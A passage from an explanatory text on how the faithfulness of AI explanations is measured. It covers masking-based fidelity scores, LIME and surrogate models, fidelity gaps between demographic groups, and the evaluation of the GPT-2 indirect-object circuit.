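Among only the comments that flipped, RoBERTa scores higher than BERT, the reverse of the overall result. Comments that didn't flip score 0, so dividing each fidelity score by the share that flipped gives the average for those that did, which is about 84 for RoBERTa and 33 for BERT. On average, RoBERTa changed its answer after losing about 16% of the words, and BERT after losing about 67%. These averages cover different comments for each classifier, and probably only about 28 for RoBERTa, so they don't show that RoBERTa is more interpretable. They do show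 that the overall fidelity scores are a poor guide to the quality of the attributions.

Crothers and colleagues point out that masking resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a small change to a text so that the classifier gets it wrong. A BERT classifier in another of their examples labelled a headline about a "recall vote" in Venezuela as world news. An attack that replaced "vote" with "election" changed the label to business news, and so did masking "vote". The headline has about 27 words and punctuation marks, so if "vote" is the first to go, its fidelity is about 0.96. A near-perfect score here comes from a classifier that fails when a single word changes. (The robustness ratio for agents would penalise such a failure.)

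They conclude that "sensitivity to iterative masking" would be a more accurate name for what these scores measure.

### Text unlike anything in training

The second objection is that heavily masked texts are out of distribution, like the X-ray with a grey rectangle over the lungs. The classifier's prediction often flips only after most of a comment has been replaced with blanks, and its training data contained no such text. Researchers who replace values inside a network, as in the study of GPT-2's circuits, have the same problem.

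To check how unusual the masked texts become, Crothers and colleagues reduced each one to a single vector by averaging the activity in the classifier's second-last layer. As they masked more words, the vectors moved away from the average for ordinary texts and became more alike. Film reviews in their sample average about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), and masking two important ones took them far outside the usual range. Wikipedia comments average 97 tokens, so masking two matters much less. But at BERT's average masking rate of 69.6%, a comment of that length has about 68 tokens masked, so the longer texts also end up out of distribution.

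RoBERTa's vectors for Wikipedia comments moved less than BERT's, which may be why RoBERTa's answers hardly changed. But the link between unusual vectors and unpredictable answers is an inference, because the researchers did not repeat the test on classifiers trained to handle blanks.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the problem is less serious for text than for images. Removing a random 10% of the input lowered the accuracy of one image classifier from 73% to 42%, but lowered that of two sentiment classifiers only from 82% to 80% and from 81% to 73%. The researchers also added increasing amounts of random noise to a good attribution, so that versions with less noise should score better. On text, the plain removal scores ranked the versions correctly almost every time.

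This is compatible with the Wikipedia case, because Zheng and colleagues ranked explanations of a single model, and any odd response to blanks affects all of them. Their test was also fairly easy, since it involved telling a good attribution from a noisy copy of itself. Two different models, however, can respond to blanks in different ways, and there is no reason for those differences to cancel out.

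### Training on attacked texts

Yoo and Qi had also found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked texts with the correct labels, seemed to raise faithfulness scores. Crothers and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They used four kinds of attack, some that swap words and others that swap characters, and trained 32 new classifiers, one for each combination of dataset, model and attack. Half of the texts in each training set were attacked texts.

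On ordinary texts, the effect of training on an attack depended on the dataset. Fidelity rose in all 16 toxic-comment classifiers, sometimes sharply. RoBERTa's score on Civil Comments rose from 5.0 to 86.9 after training on one attack and to 60.3 after training on another. For film reviews and climate tweets, some scores rose and others fell, all by less than five points.

Fidelity showed no clear pattern on attacked texts. BERT's fidelity on attacked Civil Comments rose from 34.1 to 80.7 with one attack and fell from 18.8 to 8.9 with another. RoBERTa's fell from 20.5 to 1.0 with a third attack.

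These results also undermine the original ranking of the two models. After training on an attack called HotFlip, BERT scored 62.4 on ordinary Wikipedia comments and RoBERTa scored 61.3, which shrank the gap from nearly 19 points to about one. It seems unlikely that RoBERTa was inherently less interpretable and that extra training fixed this. A change in how each classifier labels mostly blank text could alone explain the new scores, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

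Before adversarial training, successfully attacked texts nearly always had higher fidelity scores than ordinary ones. An attack works by altering a few influential words, so masking those words often restores the original answer quickly. Crothers and colleagues suggest using fidelity scores to study how many words an attack depends on.

Masking scores are meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model, but not for comparing the interpretability of different models, even when the models have similar designs.

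### Perfect explanations with different scores

Models can get different scores even when masking causes no strange behaviour at all. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two tiny models that add up four inputs, each equal to 1:

first model = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

second model = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and their coefficients are a perfectly faithful explanation. Removing inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and the second's by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1. Comprehensiveness, the average of these drops, is therefore 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, is 0.50 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The second model scores better on both measures only because it relies on fewer inputs.

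Interactions between inputs have a similar effect. If either of two words is enough to produce the answer, as with the two tags on one X-ray film, even the best possible explanation gets a low comprehensiveness score. If the answer requires both words, removing either one has as much effect as removing both.

Real classifiers differ in the same way. Edin and colleagues found that, on short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier. They also found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC scores across models.

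Their remedy is to rescale each score by the best and worst values that any ordering of the words could achieve:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both tiny models then score 1 for comprehensiveness. In the experiments, normalisation often changed which model scored higher but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within each model. This supports the limit that Crothers and colleagues set.

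Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order of the words, and a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. A faster search that keeps only the most promising orders took about ten minutes for a 512-token text. On one news dataset, the search had to keep 1,000 orders at each step to give stable results, although five had been enough elsewhere.

Edin and colleagues think normalised scores can fairly compare models, a claim Crothers and colleagues would not accept. Normalisation removes the unfairness in the tiny models. But a real classifier's highest and lowest values also come from running it on masked text, so normalisation cannot remove errors caused by the masking.

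### Retraining, fine-tuning and training with blanks

Other repairs try to bring examples with blanks into the model's training distribution. The oldest is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They remove the inputs that an attribution ranks highest in every example, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. A large fall means the removed inputs were informative. Since the new model was trained on incomplete examples, such examples are no longer out of distribution.

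The main drawback of the test is that it measures a retrained model instead of the one the attribution explains. Suppose a classifier relies on a single swear word to detect toxic comments, and the attribution correctly highlights that word. A classifier retrained without the word might learn to use the insults around it and remain just as accurate. The attribution would then get a low score even though it was right about the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that, when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

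Another problem with ROAR is that the pattern of removed inputs may itself indicate the category. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five new models for every attribution method and every level of removal.

F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, needs only one extra round of training. They make a copy of the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on inputs with random parts missing. The removals don't depend on any attribution, so they cannot leak its pattern, and the same copy works for every attribution method. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked inputs, with a limit on how many:

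number removed = the smaller of α × s and β × n

where s is the number of inputs that the explanation marks as important and n is the total. By default, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. If an explanation marks 40 words in a 100-word comment, half of them would be 20, but the limit is 10. The test therefore removes 10 of the 40 at random, repeats this 50 times and averages the loss of accuracy. The copy never has to handle more missing words than it saw in fine-tuning.

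Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the image classifier's drop in accuracy from 73% to 42%, as the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73% with a tenth of the image missing. Zheng and colleagues then tested whether each evaluation method could rank increasingly noisy versions of an attribution when removing the most important pixels. On a scale where −1 is the correct order and +1 is the reverse order, ROAR scored 0.99 in the hardest case, plain removal scored 0.81 and F-Fidelity scored −0.60. F-Fidelity ranked them perfectly in most other cases. It took 4,026 seconds to evaluate two attribution methods, compared with 7,378 for ROAR.

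F-Fidelity still tests an altered copy of the model. Heavier masking during fine-tuning made the copy handle missing pixels better but agree less with the original model. Even the default amount of masking lowered one image classifier's accuracy on complete images from 50% to 47%. Because simply removing words already worked well on text, Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler scores for models that tolerate missing inputs.

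Another option is to build masking into the training of the model that people will use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of the texts in each batch whole and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in the rest. Researchers can then test the model itself without retraining it. They also ran a statistical check for inputs that still looked unfamiliar, though such a check can't prove that there are none. The method requires the developer to train the model this way, so it cannot assess an ordinary classifier as it stands.

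Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extended the idea to a model's first and longest stage of training. Their Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens is missing, so blanks are ordinary inputs for it. The paper makes this a formal condition of faithfulness, called validity, which requires a test to use only the kinds of altered input that the model was trained on. A separate condition, agreement, requires the attribution to predict the effect of each change correctly.

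Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap is a rough upper bound on how much the masking lowers the scores, because the model's other interpretability constraints may also contribute to it.

Training the two Wikipedia classifiers on comments with masked words would not have made the comparison between them valid. A classifier trained on thousands of half-masked comments should still label a harmless one as harmless, and it would still get a fidelity score of 0 for that.

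### Stable explanations of unstable models

Explanation stability scores have a similar flaw, because they penalize a method for changing its attribution even when the model's behaviour has changed. In the Venezuelan headline, replacing "vote" with "election" changed the classifier's answer. An attribution that stayed the same would have scored as stable but probably missed the reason for the change.

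Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, test explanation methods by attacking a classifier until its answer flips, then measuring how much the ranking of the words has changed. A method fails if it gives nearly the same ranking before and after the attack. They describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. A tool that assigned random scores would also pass, because its ranking would change each time.

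Stability tests normally use only alterations that leave the predicted category unchanged. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough, because a model can process two images very differently even when they look alike to a person. When they added faint random noise to copies of one image, the model misclassified about half of them. With slightly more noise, it misclassified 85%.

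They then compared well-trained image classifiers with versions whose training was stopped early. For chest X-rays, the two versions were 94.5% and 76.5% accurate. A standard stability score ranked the same attribution methods differently for the two versions. One method ranked third for the good X-ray classifier and last for the poor one, so the score depended partly on the quality of the model.

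Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing attributions only between images that receive similar raw scores from the model. To produce suitable variants, they train a small image generator for each test image, which takes 46 seconds to about three minutes. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order whether the classifier was good or poor.

The solution is only partial, because a model can give two images the same score for different reasons, and the experiments allowed the raw scores to differ by as much as 5, which can change the odds of an answer by a factor of almost 150. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over many noisy copies of an image, came second for stability but last on a removal-based test of fidelity.

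## Simple models that stand in for a network

Masking tests alter a network's inputs and record its outputs to check an existing explanation. The same method can also produce an explanation. A researcher collects many inputs and the network's outputs for them, then fits a simple model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, to reproduce those outputs. People read this simple model, called a surrogate model, as an explanation of the network.

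A surrogate is trained like an ordinary model, except that it learns from the network's answers, mistakes included, instead of the correct ones. A global surrogate imitates the network on all its inputs. A local surrogate imitates it only near one chosen input, where a much simpler formula may do, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight.

### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used local method called LIME. It needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. For a text, it goes as follows:

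1. Make several thousand variants of the text by removing random selections of its words.
2. Run the classifier on each variant and record the probability it gives to the answer in question.
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using weight = exp(−distance² ÷ σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each one present. The best formula minimises the sum over variants of weight × (classifier's output − formula's output)².

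The amounts in the formula are the explanation. (The default software for text uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps these amounts small, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes.)

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on new posts. For one post, the words LIME ranked highest included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was using a shortcut, much like the metal tag on the X-rays, that could not be detected from the accuracy score alone.

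A linear formula can't express every kind of behaviour, even close to one input. Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad" a 90% chance of being positive, "not" alone 30%, "bad" alone 10% and an empty text 50%. With equal weights, the best linear formula for these four outputs is

0.25 + 0.3 (if "not" is present) + 0.1 (if "bad" is present)

The formula gives "bad" a positive influence and misses every output by 25 percentage points, because the classifier responds to the two words together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring the formula's error on the variants and showing it to the user. A small error would not guarantee a faithful explanation, since the variants are damaged texts and the classifier may respond to them in unusual ways.

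### Agreement and accuracy

For models that predict a quantity, researchers usually measure the fit with R²:

R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the target)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With a surrogate, there are three R² scores to keep apart:

- The surrogate's agreement with the network, where the target is the network's output. This is surrogate fidelity.
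- The surrogate's accuracy on the data, where the target is the true answer.
- The network's accuracy on the data, also against the true answer.

In an invented example, a network predicts rents from floor area. A straight-line increase with area accounts for 80% of the variance in rents. A bend in the line accounts for another 8%, because very small and very large flats cost more than the line predicts. The remaining 12% is chance. The network learns both the line and the bend, so its R² is 0.88. A linear model trained on the rents learns only the line, so its R² is 0.80.

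A linear surrogate fitted to the network finds the same line. Its agreement with the network is high, at 80 ÷ 88, or 0.91, but its accuracy on the rents is 0.80, no better than the plain model's. The surrogate therefore scores well as an explanation even though it leaves out the bend, which was the only reason to use a network.

No linear surrogate could have done better than the plain model, because least squares gives that model the lowest squared error of any linear formula on its data.

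### The linearity score

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured all three scores on real data. The paper, which ICLR's 2026 listings include, calls the surrogate's agreement the linearity score:

λ = 1 − average of (network's output − linear surrogate's output)² ÷ variance of the network's output

A λ near 1 means that the network behaves almost like a linear formula, whether or not the data do.

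| Data | Agreement (λ) | Plain linear model | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve, x × sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial curve is a check that λ works. No straight line fits the curve, and λ is correctly about zero. On insurance costs, the surrogate's predictions closely match the network's, but they are much less accurate than those of either the network or the plain linear model.

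The surrogate could be expected to do no better than the plain model, for the reason given above, but the size of the drop is odd. When both are fitted by least squares on the same data, the gap between them equals the part of the network's error that a linear formula could have predicted. Here the gap is 0.11 and the network's whole error is 0.13, so a simple linear correction should have raised the network's R² to about 0.98. That seems implausibly high, and some of the drop may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the models. The basic point doesn't depend on the size of the drop, since a surrogate at 0.78 would also have lost the network's whole advantage.

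Eshbaugh used the third dataset, on California house prices, to test a change of conditions, training the network only on the middle 80% of the income range and then testing it there and at both ends.

| Income range | Agreement (λ) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

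Between the middle and the top, agreement between the surrogate and the network stays the same, but the network's error nearly doubles and the surrogate becomes the better predictor. Someone who monitored only agreement would not have noticed that the network had become unreliable. However, agreement of 0.65 is modest, so of the three cases, only the insurance data had a high-fidelity surrogate that predicted badly.

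A more flexible surrogate can reproduce more of the network. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted random forests, which average many decision trees, to a network that grades essays. The forests reproduced the network's scores with an R² of 0.81 to 0.95. The paper requires this kind of check before interpreting a surrogate, and it interprets only the part of the scoring that the surrogate reproduced. This rule is sensible, but in the rent example the 9% that the surrogate missed was the part that mattered.

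### Gaps between groups

An average can also hide people for whom the surrogate is much worse. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, presented at the fairness conference FAccT, measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race. Their models gave yes-or-no answers, so fidelity in the table below is the share of people for whom the explanation and the model agree. They computed two gaps:

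shortfall = average fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

group gap = average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups

These are the results for LIME explanations of a neural network, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Records | Groups | Shortfall | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
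| Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Average fidelity was above 84% in every case, so the average barely reflected the large gaps. For logistic regression, which is already close to linear, no shortfall exceeded 2.0 points. Two kinds of global surrogate for the neural network had shortfalls of 11.5 and 13.5 points on the bar exam data and at most 1.2 points on the other datasets.

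The worst-served group can be the majority. With two groups, the shortfall divided by the gap between the groups gives the better-served group's share of the data. In the income dataset, that is 6.9 ÷ 20.6, or about a third, so the larger group, men, received the poorer explanations.

SHAP, another popular attribution method, had no gaps when it used all the features. It divides a model's output among the features so that the shares add up exactly to the output, which guarantees agreement but doesn't show whether each share is right.

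Balagopalan and colleagues had mixed success in closing the gaps. Training LIME's formulas further on the examples they first got wrong helped in three of the four settings. For decision trees, balancing the groups in the training data mostly didn't help. Training the bar-exam network itself to treat the groups more equally cut one tree's group gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but made the network perform worse. A small gap can also be a bad sign, because a network that gives nearly everyone the same answer is easy to imitate for every group.

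In a simulation of an admissions officer who relies on the explanations, gaps in fidelity led to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. The simulation's assumptions about human behaviour came from studies of a different task, so the number is only a rough illustration of the harm.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used artificial data to look for the causes of gaps in explanation fidelity between groups. Having few training examples from one group had little effect, with a gap of at most 1.6 points. The gap reached 4.5 points when one group's training examples came from only part of its normal range, and 27.6 points when a feature had a different relationship to the outcome in each group. Gaps were generally larger for neural networks than for logistic regression. Collecting more data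 from a neglected group may therefore do little to improve its explanations if the network's behaviour for that group is harder for a simple formula to copy.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended the question to text, using six attribution methods and five language models. They found a statistically significant difference between male and female texts in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations, though that figure covers complexity and stability as well as faithfulness. The differences remained common even in models trained only on sentence pairs identical except for gendered words.

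Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the gap. But they measure faithfulness by masking words, so the gap may instead come from a classifier's default label, as with the film review that never flipped. One of their tasks is to identify the gender in a sentence. If a classifier defaults to "male" once the gendered words are gone, masking barely changes the output for male sentences and changes it sharply for female ones. For each model, the faithfulness gap often ran in the same direction whichever attribution method they used, which fits this account.

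### From the model to the world

Scientists often want an explanation to tell them about more than the network. A biologist who trains a network to recognise diseased tissue hopes to learn about the disease. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and fidelity aren't enough for this. Reliability compares predictions with outcomes, and fidelity compares the explanation with the model, so neither measures whether the explanation matches how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. They work through three cases, each harder to detect than the last.

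Networks trained to detect a viral lung infection from X-rays relied partly on the markers that show left and right. Researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heatmaps were faithful throughout, but they did not distinguish markers from signs of disease. Telling them apart required knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from.

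Suppose sick patients in every hospital lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A network that relies on posture and a network that relies on the lungs then make identical predictions on every available film, so no test on those films can distinguish them. A film of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish them, but someone has to arrange that case deliberately, which requires the idea of separating posture from disease.

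A model can be right about every input and still work differently from the thing it predicts. Suppose a bricklayer builds a wall with one brick in the top row, two in the next, three in the next and so on. A wall with n rows has 1 + 2 + … + n bricks. A model that computes n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 always gives the right number, but a faithful explanation of the model would describe a multiplication and a halving, and building the wall involved neither.

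A scientist's model might happen to work the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin reply that the scientist would have exactly the same evidence if it didn't, so the scores don't justify believing that it does, even when the belief is true. They respond similarly to the proposal to build known causes into the model. An explanation may then describe the real structure, but only because the scientist put it there.

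The argument is convincing for hidden mechanisms, but less so for what Oh and Jin call counterfactual organisation (what would happen if something were different), which they also count as structure. A model that correctly predicted the result of every deliberate change to its inputs would have to be right about which inputs make a difference. But ordinary test sets contain few such changes, so most reliability scores don't support counterfactual claims.

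### Hypotheses, associations and predictions

One defence of these methods, made in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), is that explanations need only suggest ideas, which scientists then test by other means. The paper's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best-performing network focused on other cells and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

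Oh and Jin accept this use. They allow claims about how something might work and rule out only claims about how it does work. They add that even a candidate hypothesis needs outside support, such as existing theory or a possible test. The diabetes study fits this description well. Its evidence about fat cells comes from direct measurements, not from the network's accuracy. The measurements establish an association but don't show that fat cells cause damage.

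Some claims about the world need less support from outside the model. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon, and design explanation methods for the second purpose. In their example, a network predicts students' mathematics grades from many attributes. They estimate the expected mathematics grade for students with a given Portuguese grade by averaging the network's predictions over those students. The estimate was precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and poor outside that range, where there were few students. The method reveals only associations, which Oh and Jin explicitly exclude from what they mean by structure, so the two papers are compatible.

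A different reply comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán applies this view to algorithms, arguing that people may believe a reliable algorithm's output without seeing how it works. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Its record seems to justify believing the next prediction. Oh and Jin agree that tracking outcomes is enough for prediction, and deny only that it is enough for claims about mechanism.

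Durán doesn't think accuracy alone makes an algorithm reliable, however. One of his examples is a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When its developers retrained it on random labels as a kind of control, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that it justified calling anyone a criminal. For reliability, he also requires sound scientific practice and scrutiny by the relevant research community.

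This makes reliabilism more plausible but harder to apply, because no single score measures those requirements. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) adds that assessing reliability must include considering the people involved and what is at stake. The X-ray network that used the metal tag was right 94% of the time at its own hospital. That might be enough for deciding which films a radiologist should look at first, but not for sending patients home.

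## The circuit for completing names in GPT-2

A surrogate model is a separate formula, so it can match a network's outputs and still work differently inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network through its own parts instead. They look for a circuit that performs a particular task. They test it by replacing values inside the network, much as others test word scores by masking words.

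The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million weights.

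GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head moves information from earlier words to the current one, and its attention pattern sets how much it takes from each word. A feed-forward block processes each word's information separately. The circuit consists of 26 of the 144 heads, and its main steps are:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
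2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two further groups help detect the repetition. The negative name-mover heads make the model less likely to predict the correct name. The last group, the backup name-mover heads, takes over the copying when researchers disable the ordinary name movers.

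Wang and colleagues also checked what individual heads do. For example, when they fed the name-mover heads one name at a time, the same name was among the top five candidates in the output more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### The 87% score

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measure the preference for the correct name by

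logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

A positive value means that the model favours "Mary", and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The full model averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1.

They tested the circuit as follows:

1. Write sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name is repeated, so there is no single right answer.
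2. Run the model on these sentences and record each head's average output at each word position, separately for each template.
3. Run the model on an ordinary prompt, but replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average.
4. Average the resulting logit difference over many prompts and compare it with the full model's.

The circuit's average was 0.46 below the full model's, or about 3.10, so

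logit difference recovered = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87%

A head's average output still carries information the sentences share, such as that a name comes next, but not which name. Setting the outputs to zero would remove both kinds of information. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's usual output.

The 87% score depends on the 12 feed-forward blocks as well as the 26 heads that the circuit explains. The circuit leaves these blocks out, but they all kept running during the test, and the model can't do the task if every block after the first is disabled.

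### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can recover the full logit difference and still omit much of what the model uses. If a model contains two identical circuits and either one is enough to produce the answer, an explanation that describes only one of them would score 100% on this measure.

Something similar happens in GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, and compares what is left:

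incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. A complete circuit would have a low score for every possible K. There are far too many sets to test them all, so the researchers tested random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built by a search that added one head at a time to make the score as high as possible. The circuit did well on the random sets and whole groups. But the search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

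Minimality tests for the opposite fault, which is including heads that do nothing. For each head v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

minimality = |F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K)|

Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a lenient test, since 1% is a small effect and the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head.

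A simpler circuit shows why the extra tests are needed. It leaves out the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 0.46 of the 26-head circuit. Anyone who chose by this score alone would pick the simpler circuit. But it did much worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads, because the model had backups that the simpler circuit lacked. (The search for the worst sets defeated both circuits about equally.)

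The circuit also helped predict when the model would be unreliable. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues therefore put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

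### Six choices in every ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit with small changes to the procedure. They list six choices that together define an ablation:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads, single neurons |
| Type of component | Nodes (a part's whole output), edges (what one part receives from another), full paths from input to output |
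| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another prompt (resampling) |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Start from a normal prompt and remove information, or start from an altered prompt and restore it |
| Set | The circuit itself, or everything outside it |

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

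Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing whole head outputs. When Miller and colleagues replaced values on single connections instead, the scores rose substantially. Replacing values with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole outputs. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.

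The version that best fits the original hypothesis replaces individual connections and distinguishes between token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when an ablation removes parts that make the model favor the correct name less.

Scores rose as the researchers used more sentences to compute the averages. They were also higher for prompts that begin "When John and Mary" than for those that begin "When Mary and John". In both cases, "John" is the name that appears again later in the prompt.

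Miller and colleagues argue that if the original researchers had gotten a different score, such as one above 100% or below 0%, they would have been less confident in their circuit and might have included different connections. That seems right. The 87% is a sound measurement of one experiment, but it isn't a fixed property of the circuit.

### One circuit, two averages

The order of averaging and dividing can also change the score. Suppose a circuit has these logit differences on two prompts:

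| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.5 | 67% or 125% |

Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5 ÷ 2.25, or 67%. Averaging the two percentages gives 125%. The circuit seems to fall short of the model by the first method and to exceed it by the second. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

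Averaging first also lets errors cancel. If the model's differences were 4 and 2 and the circuit's were 2 and 4, the score would be 100%, although the circuit would be wrong by 2 points on both prompts.

On the real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

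Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think most of this variation is harmless. They studied three tasks, including name completion, with a score that also divides by the full model's behaviour on each prompt. The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the model hardly preferred either answer, so the score divided by a number close to zero. Before division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Prompt 2 in the table is a mild example. Its 200% comes from an error of 0.5, while the 50% for Prompt 1 comes from an error of 2.

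This is a good explanation of the extreme outliers, but it doesn't rule out real mismatches on other prompts. Wu and colleagues also did not retest Wang's hand-built circuit. A simple remedy is to report the average size of the error in logits, which is 1.25 in the table. This avoids the division and prevents errors in opposite directions from canceling.

### A toy model with two correct circuits

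Researchers don't know the true circuit in GPT-2, so Miller and colleagues also used a tiny network made without any training. A tool called Tracr compiled a short program directly into the network's weights. At each position in a string, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are "x".

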